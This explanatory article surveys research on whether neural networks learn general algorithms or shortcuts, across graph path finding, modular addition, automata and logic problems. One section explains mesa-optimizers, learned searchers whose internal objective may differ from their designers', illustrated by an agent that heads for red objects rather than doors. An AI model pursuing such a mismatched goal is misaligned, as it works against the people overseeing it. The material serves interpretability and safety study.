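# Whether neural networks learn real algorithms or shortcuts, and what that means for detecting optimizers

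## Algorithms, shortcuts and learned optimizers: the terms and the tests

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, sets the weights automatically, changing them a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a set of examples move closer to the right answers. The procedure responds only to the outputs, so two networks can give the same answers but compute them in quite different ways. A task is algorithmic if a known step-by-step procedure determines its correct answers. For such tasks, researchers can ask fairly precisely whether a trained network runs a general procedure or relies on patterns that happen to hold in its training data.

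The question also matters for AI safety because one general procedure a network might learn is search, in which it generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them and chooses by the score. Researchers call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. If its scoring differs from what its designers intended, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Small algorithmic tasks are among the few settings where researchers can look for mesa-optimizers in detail.

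### One graph, two ways to solve it

In one example, a graph has seven vertices, A to G, and six one-way edges: A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and D→G. The task is to name the first step on the shortest route from A to G.

Breadth-first search works outward from the start in rings. It keeps a queue of vertices it has found but not yet examined, and notes which vertex led to each one. The queue begins with A alone. Examining A adds B and C. Examining B adds D and E, and examining C adds F. Examining D adds G, the goal, so the search stops. Tracing the notes back from G gives the route A→B→D→G, so the first step is B. Because the search finishes each ring before starting the next, on any graph the first route it finds to a vertex is a shortest one.

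A rule that needs less computation is to step to the neighbour with the most outgoing edges. B has two and C has one, so this rule also picks B. A vertex with many outgoing edges leads to more places, so in a large collection of random graphs the goal will more often be reachable from it.

If the edge D→G is replaced with F→G, breadth-first search returns A→C→F→G, with C as the first step. The edge-counting rule still counts two edges at B and one at C, so it still gives B, but no route now leads from B to G. The rule is a statistical shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training distribution because of a correlation there and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

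Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a similar rule in real networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, to mark which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The training graphs were random, with 20 nodes and an 8% chance of an edge between any two. On new graphs from the same generator, a two-layer transformer got almost every graph entirely right. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate ten-node clusters with every possible edge inside each, it got almost none entirely right. Adding layers and tuning the training settings did not help. The researchers trace the failure to a rule based on degree, the number of edges at a node. In a random graph, two high-degree nodes usually have a path between them, but in the two-cluster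 graphs many high-degree pairs do not.

Neither accuracy on the training data nor accuracy on a test set from the same source could have revealed this, since the correlation holds in both. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish rules that fit only the training examples, rules that also work on new examples from the same distribution, and rules that still work when the distribution changes. In their toy example, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, while moons were in the other two corners and were also smaller. The network could therefore classify every training image correctly by shape, size or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule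 counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Algorithmic tasks mostly avoid this problem, because the procedure determines the right answer for every input, including unusual ones.

Models that score about the same on familiar kinds of problem can score very differently on new ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports on transformers trained on chains of operations on binary numbers, each time with one pair of operations held back. Accuracy on the kinds of chain seen in training was 88–94% in every case, but accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 73.2% down to 28.2% in four cases that the paper examines. The worst case involved a right shift, which discards the last binary digit, so several inputs share one output and the visible examples constrain the rule less. Even 28.2% was well above the 7.2% from a method that only interpolates between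 known examples, so networks can evidently learn something between a rule and a shortcut.

### Parallel shortcuts and the limits of one pass

The word "shortcut" has a second meaning. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use it for any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The textbook procedure reads the string from left to right and flips a stored bit at every one, so it takes as many steps as the string has symbols. The paper shows that one transformer layer can do the same job. Its attention mechanism, which lets each position gather information from the others, adds up all the ones at once, and the rest of the layer converts the count to odd or even. "Parallel shortcut" is a safer name for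 such a solution, because it doesn't depend on a lucky correlation and is correct for inputs up to the length for which it is built.

In practice, the two kinds can be hard to distinguish. A network that computes parity by counting also has to learn which counts are odd, and its training data may contain few examples of very high or very low counts. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones or lengthened the strings, their transformers' accuracy fell. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a stored state forward, kept perfect accuracy. Such a transformer runs a legitimate algorithm that fails for some counts, and on a new distribution this failure looks just like the failure of a statistical shortcut.

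Parallel shortcuts suit transformers because a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, goes through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the network can perform sequential steps only across layers. If each layer extended a breadth-first search by one edge, three layers would find G in the graph above but miss any goal four edges away.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by proving that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate in the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Most complexity theorists conjecture that TC⁰ excludes graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether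 a path joins two nodes (*Let Me Think!*, 2025). Making the network wider does not remove the limit. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), extra width and precision only add room to store intermediate values. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, settles whether randomness helps computers with very little memory but lists no proof of the conjecture about graph connectivity, so the limit remains conditional on it.

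The limit also applies to inputs that grow without end, and may not matter for inputs of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that the number of layers needed for graph connectivity grows only with the logarithm of the input size. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for about two billion. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

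In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, a few layers can connect distant nodes because each layer can triple the distance covered. They represent the graph as a square table M, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 1 for each node paired with itself. The entry for two nodes in Mᵏ is positive exactly when one lies within k steps of the other. An attention layer in their model multiplies three copies of its input together, so one layer can turn M into M³, the next turns M³ into M⁹, and L layers cover distances up to 3ᴸ. They also prove that any such network whose weights are never negative fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Consistent with this limit, trained networks with two layers were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that, even though training did not prevent negative weights.

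A language model can also get past the limits of a single forward pass by writing out its reasoning, because it takes its own words back in as input and runs another forward pass for each new word. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 analysis requires the number of written steps to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) likewise finds that, with only logarithmically many steps, a transformer of fixed precision can solve only problems that a very weak class of circuits can solve.

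### Mesa-optimizers and the case for expecting them

The vocabulary for learned search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on the training objective. When it trains a neural network, it is called the base optimizer. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

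Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it runs no optimization; its designer did the optimizing. A network could likewise consistently find short paths through graphs without comparing any routes.

The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, and nobody specifies it. This makes the problem in the stars and moons example worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door and trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent meets a blue door. An agent that has learned the second objective would then walk skilfully to the wrong object.

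Why should training produce search at all? The paper's first reason is generalization. A base optimizer has to prepare the network for every situation in advance, whereas a network that searches can work on the one situation in front of it. A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest must be spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

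(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. As N grows the first term shrinks and the second doesn't. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 5x². With ten situations the best x is 1, which lifts the total from 100 bits to 100.5, hardly worth the bother. With a hundred situations the best x is 10, and the total rises from 10 bits to 15. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that every situation needs a completely separate policy, because a good heuristic is useful precisely when it covers many situations at once.

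Their second reason is the compression of complex policies. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. A base optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might therefore arrive at a general maze solver even if training used only one maze.

The same paper also gives reasons why a network might not learn search. Search adds nothing on a task with simple rules for perfect play, such as tic-tac-toe. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Pressure to compute quickly favours ready-made heuristics, since search does its work at run time. A fixed number of layers creates the same pressure, so the case for learned search is weaker for one forward pass of a transformer than for a network that can store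 results and keep computing. Later writers have disputed both the paper's argument and its definition. The 2019 paper presented no trained network as an example, which it attributed partly to the lack of tools good enough to tell whether a network was searching.

### From test scores to weights

Those tools have improved, and they differ widely in what they can establish. The weakest evidence comes from an out-of-distribution test, such as the moved edge in the seven-vertex graph. Failing the test shows that a network does not run breadth-first search on all graphs, but passing shows only that it doesn't use the one rule the test was built to catch. For example, the rule "pick the neighbour whose own neighbours have the most outgoing edges" gives the right first step on both versions of the graph but will fail on a larger one. Nor does failure prove that a network uses a shortcut, since the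 parity counter and the 3ᴸ network both run real algorithms within their range and break down outside it.

A more specific test is to give the network extra computing steps. Some networks run the same block of layers repeatedly, and an experimenter can let it run more times than it did in training. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction for connectivity works this way, with the same weights for every input and more repetitions for larger graphs. If a network runs a breadth-first search at one ring per repetition, more repetitions should let it find more distant goals. A rule that counts edges at the neighbours of A finishes in the first round, so more repetitions wouldn't improve its results. Improvement is therefore good evidence of an iterative process, but it doesn't show which one. Searching outward from the start, searching backward from the goal and comparing whole plans could all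 benefit from more time. The test doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, because its number of layers is fixed.

To find out what a network represents on the way to its answer, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activations. For the graph task, a natural target would be each vertex's distance from A, which breadth-first search computes and the edge-counting rule doesn't. High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network computes these distances, because the activations may still contain the full list of edges, and a large enough probe could run the search itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, therefore describes control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorizing. If a probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the original target is very little evidence of what the network represents. *Excess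 Separability* (2026) points out that negative results are weak too, since the failure of a linear probe, the simplest kind, shows only that the quantity is not linearly readable from the activations tested.

A network can carry information that it never uses, so even a sound probe leaves open whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes that probing cannot show whether a task needs the property in question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses with causal experiments.

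Activation patching is the main experiment of that type. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The two versions of the seven-vertex graph would also suit this experiment, since they differ in one edge and have different answers. If patching one activation switched a network's first step from B to C, that activation would hold some information about where the goal lies.

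*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting an activation from a working run into a failing run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting an activation from a failing run into a working run tests whether the component is necessary. If an output needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both, but the necessity test finds them because spoiling either one breaks the output. If each component can do the job alone, spoiling one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both.

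Ablation also tests necessity, by setting a component's activation to zero or to its average and measuring the loss. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component carries, while patching changes only what differs between two inputs. Ablation can also make an important component look minor, because in some language models other components compensate when one is removed (backup behaviour). Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

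Both methods give evidence only about the inputs the experimenter tried. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the results can also depend on how the input is corrupted and how success is measured, and some corruptions may put a network into states it never enters in normal use. Patching can show look-ahead, in which a network uses a representation of a future move to choose the present one. A single remembered line of play is enough for look-ahead, but a mesa-optimizer must search, which requires several candidates and a score that decides among them. An experimenter would have to find and alter those as well.

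Reading the weights gives the strongest evidence, because the weights determine the output on every possible input. Ye and colleagues could do this for their simplified transformer. They proved that if relabelling the nodes makes no difference to how the network works, and no weight is negative, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, and across layers it computes the powers of M. The other adds up values over the whole graph, regardless of which nodes are connected, and yields products of node degrees. Each layer's weight matrix can therefore contain both the algorithm (the first part) and the shortcut (the second), and the share of each can be measured.

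The split also explains the failure on two chains. Nodes in a ten-node chain are at most nine steps apart, which is within reach of two layers, so the network could have solved them. But some of the random graphs it was trained on contained connected nodes more than nine steps apart. The algorithmic part could not link these nodes, so the network could reduce its error on them only by relying on degrees. Ye and colleagues then trained a one-layer model only on graphs within its reach, and the algorithmic share of its weights rose to nearly 100%. In a further experiment with mixed data, models solved the chains perfectly once that share passed roughly 90%. Restricting the training data in the same way also let a standard two-layer transformer solve the chains, but the evidence there was again an out-of-distribution test. The weights could be read clearly only in the other architecture, which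 Ye and colleagues chose because it is easy to analyse.

A complete reading of a network may show that it is not an optimizer. For example, a network that computes powers of M runs a general algorithm that is correct on every graph within its range. But it finds all the connections at once by multiplication, without proposing candidate routes or scoring anything against an objective, so it is not a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

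## Modular addition and finite automata

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. It is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out nearly everything a trained network does.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights. The network soon memorized every training pair but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, because it had learned a general rule. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

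### The Clock algorithm

The rule places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. The network stores the point as two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. The network gets the coordinates of the total from the standard identities:

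cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a twelve-hour dial with k = 1, each hour spans 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The cosine of the summed angle is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Those are the coordinates of 30°, so the answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. The answer 2 scores 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

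With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next-highest answers 0.998, a very small margin. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The next-highest answers at k = 14 are the numbers eight away from the right answer, but these score −0.99 at k = 35. If all five circles counted equally, each of these numbers would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

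Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as in the outputs. The matrix that turns the last hidden activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those frequencies made the network no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also reduced its error on unseen pairs, so most of what the sum leaves out was noise.

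The formula also let them follow the algorithm through training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy, which came when weight decay removed the memorized table. A test on unseen pairs in the middle of training would therefore have missed the algorithm already forming in the weights.

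The Clock network computes the angle of the total before its last step. It then converts that angle back into a number by scoring all 113 answers and picking the highest. This last step looks a little like search, but any network that picks one answer from a list ends in much the same way, so counting it as search would make almost every classifier a mesa-optimizer.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b, and a transformer's attention mechanism can do that. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59, some of them with attention fixed so that it could only average its inputs. These networks also learned to add perfectly, but by a different method called the Pizza algorithm.

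It starts from the same circle and takes the point midway between the two numbers:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On the twelve-hour dial, 10 + 3, 12 + 1 and 6 + 7 all make 1, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 15° and 195°. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the network's simple units can easily produce absolute values. The resulting score is approximately

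|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 on a clock dial have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their totals differ. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it and get weak scores. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

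The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low for a Pizza network and high for a Clock network. It was 0.17 in a network with fixed attention and 0.85 in an ordinary transformer. When they deleted all but one circle from the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every pair with certain differences wrong. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this reduced network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

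To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers, varying the strength of attention between fixed and normal. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. By the paper's criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did about 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The paper left the other arrangements, including some lines and three-dimensional curves, for later study. Perfect accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned.

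A network can also look disorderly because researchers measure it wrongly. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime found that they used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the Clock. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent disorder disappears when each number is written as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the network does this addition on circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric scheme in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures, so the scheme is not limited to transformers trained on symbols.

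### One network, two explanations

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to take two of these rearrangements and output the result of doing one after the other.

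They concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. The Clock is a special case because a 2 × 2 matrix can represent a rotation. Two patterns that the theory predicts explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only those two patterns cut its error on unseen pairs by 70%.

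In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Instead, almost every neuron sorted the rearrangements into a few classes, called cosets. For example, one class contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to fifth place. A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined rearrangement belongs to its class, so a nonzero output rules that class out. Five objects and five places make 25 classes of this type, enough to identify any rearrangement.

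Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence that the network uses matrices fits equally well with it using cosets. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, the network's accuracy was destroyed, but reversing both signs did no harm, as the coset account predicts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both earlier accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices only shuffle among themselves. In the simplest case there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. A full circuit has neurons for every pair of vectors in the set, an arrangement the earlier accounts left out.

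Wu and colleagues then tested explanations more strictly by writing programs that use an explanation to calculate, from the weights, a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation captures real structure, the program should finish faster than a check of every input and still give a high guarantee. They tried this on 100 networks trained on five objects. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero every time. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time a full check takes, but gave zero for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. Still, a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

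Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but a wrong explanation can also pass them. This is the more worrying of their findings for work on larger networks, where no one can write a proof of this kind and interventions are usually the best evidence available.

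### Finite automata and parallel shortcuts

All the tasks so far combine just two inputs. A finite automaton reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A rule δ gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol: qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). The automaton for parity has two states, odd and even. Keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them takes 120 states, one for each possible order. The obvious procedure applies δ once per symbol, which usually takes far more steps than a transformer has layers.

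Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length. It can do this by combining the changes of state before working out any state. Each symbol stands for a function from old states to new ones, and functions can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. One layer combines the functions for neighbouring pairs of symbols, the next combines pairs into fours, and seven layers cover 100 symbols.

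For a class of automata called solvable, the number of layers does not need to grow with the input. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that these automata can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset, and a single transformer layer can simulate either. Parity is one such counter. Automata that track rearrangements of three objects are solvable, but those that track rearrangements of five are not. For automata that are not solvable, a fixed number of layers is not enough unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ.

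To test whether training finds these parallel shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task. For every automaton, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, and the more complex automata needed more layers. These figures are for the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, so gradient descent can find these shortcuts, but not reliably.

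Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the parity networks' errors on longer strings and unusual counts of ones. Varying the position labels during training only partly helped with length. When they had the transformer write down each state as it went and attend mainly to recent symbols, it kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and unusual proportions of ones. But it was no longer using a parallel shortcut, since it now took one step per symbol, as the textbook procedure does.

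Liu and colleagues did not try to establish in general which shortcuts their networks had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied which procedures language models learn for tracking rearrangements of three and five objects. They trained models, most of them already pretrained on text, to give the order of the objects after every step of 100-step sequences. They listed four possible procedures and worked out what probes and activation patching should show for each. For example, the number of positions where the answer can be read from the activations should grow steadily from layer to layer if a model handles one more rearrangement per layer, but double at each layer if it combines rearrangements in pairs, then fours.

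Some models showed the doubling pattern from Liu and colleagues' proof. The others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used doubling to find the correct order among those left. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking. They also did not find the fixed-depth solution, even with three objects, for which one exists. They note that matching a procedure's pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model runs that procedure.

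Sometimes the order of the training examples alone decided which method a model learned. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate up to about the training length, after which accuracy fell steeply, though pure doubling usually stayed accurate for longer. Models that began with odd and even still got that part right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. The errors therefore came from the step that fills in the remaining information, which Li and colleagues suspect relies on heuristics or memorization. They could also influence which method a model learned through earlier training. Models that first practised telling odd from even went on to use it, while randomly initialized models that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents settled on pure doubling.

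### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

Transformers can apply some algorithms to inputs much longer than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. The networks generalized to longer inputs on four of them: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Networks trained to count over sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. The networks did not generalize on addition, parity, or copying strings of two repeating symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five symbols longer than in training.

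The contrast between the two copying tasks suggests why. If every symbol is different, the network can find the symbol it just wrote in the input and copy the one after it, however long the input is. If symbols repeat, it has to track exact positions, and what it learned about positions 1 to 40 may not apply to position 50.

Zhou and colleagues made this idea precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer will tend to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out statistical shortcuts, meaning shorter programs that fit the data but fail on other inputs.

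The conjecture suggested ways to repair the failures. For parity, the researchers labelled the positions and had the network write down a running answer. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 symbols then made no errors on strings of 50. For addition, they added labels and had the network write the answer from the last digit backwards, so that each carry depended on the digit it had just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry passed through every digit. With the digits in the usual order, the same labels were enough for long carries only when the training data included many more examples of long carries.

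Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights implement its programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large untrained transformer mixes many computations. Even so, the idea has held up well. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of it for an idealized setting, using a related language, C-RASP. The paper also tests transformers on several automata that Liu and colleagues' results show they can represent. The transformers generalized to longer inputs on only some of these automata, in line with whether C-RASP could express them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive account available.

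*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the network instead of the task. Its transformer repeats the same layers more times on harder inputs, which improved results on longer cases of parity, copying and addition.

An experimenter can't tell from any of this how much testing is enough. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can calculate how long the training examples must be to guarantee right answers at every length, even for C-RASP programs with only two layers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, they proved that a sufficient length can be calculated but is exponentially large, and that this bound cannot be improved. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) estimates how many examples are needed as well as how long they must be, though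 the constants are very large at ordinary training precision. Guaranteeing right answers at every length would therefore probably require understanding the network's weights.

### AlgZoo

Fully explaining how a neural network works is hard even when the network is tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers). They come from the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically. The largest network that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it has spent serious effort has 432, and the group has not been able to explain it fully. That network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and reports the position of the second largest.

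Hilton's standard requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by deduction from its structure, without running the network on sample inputs. For full understanding, the number of bits of the network's success left unexplained must also be no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the weights. Hilton cites the work on modular addition and group operations as earlier attempts at full understanding, but does not think the field is close to achieving it for the AlgZoo networks. Hilton would regard it as a major breakthrough just to deduce the 432-parameter network's accuracy as precisely as random testing can estimate it with the same amount of computation.

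## Path finding in graphs by transformers

When a network does modular addition or tracks the state of an automaton, each step follows directly from the one before. Path finding also requires choosing between edges, because several may leave a vertex, only some lead to the goal, and the difference may not show until many steps later. This makes it one of the simplest tasks on which a network could learn to search. In early attempts, transformers trained on path finding or closely related tasks often learned shortcuts instead.

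### Logic problems with telltale statistics

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT, a language model, on short logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts (Alice is smart), some rules (if smart and cautious, then sad) and a query (is Alice sad?). The adjectives have no meaning apart from the rules. If every rule had a single condition, this would be path finding, with adjectives as vertices and rules as edges. SimpleLogic also allows rules with two or three conditions, which makes the problems somewhat harder than path finding. The longest chains of reasoning in the data took six steps.

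Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT has enough layers to solve problems of up to ten steps. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer applies all the rules once, and this version solved every such problem.

To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows from them. The "answers first" method randomly labels each statement true or false, then picks facts and rules that fit those labels. Either method can produce any problem in the family, so a network that had learned the logic should do equally well on both. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in per cent by number of reasoning steps.

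| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data didn't solve the problem. The model did well on both kinds, but its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

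One cause is the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more likely to be "true" when a problem has many rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data so that "true" and "false" were equally common at every rule count up to 80. On the rebalanced problems, the original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so it had been using the count. A new model trained on the rebalanced data reached 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3%.

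That is still poor, and the researchers argue that nobody could remove all such cues. In the rules-first data, the answer is "true" for 90.8% of problems with 15 facts. This rises to 97.5% for those whose rules also have a certain average length, and to 99.1% if they have exactly 58 rules as well. Balancing the answers for this one combination would require generating at least 55 times as much data. These correlations come from logic itself, so a better data generator can weaken them but will not easily remove them.

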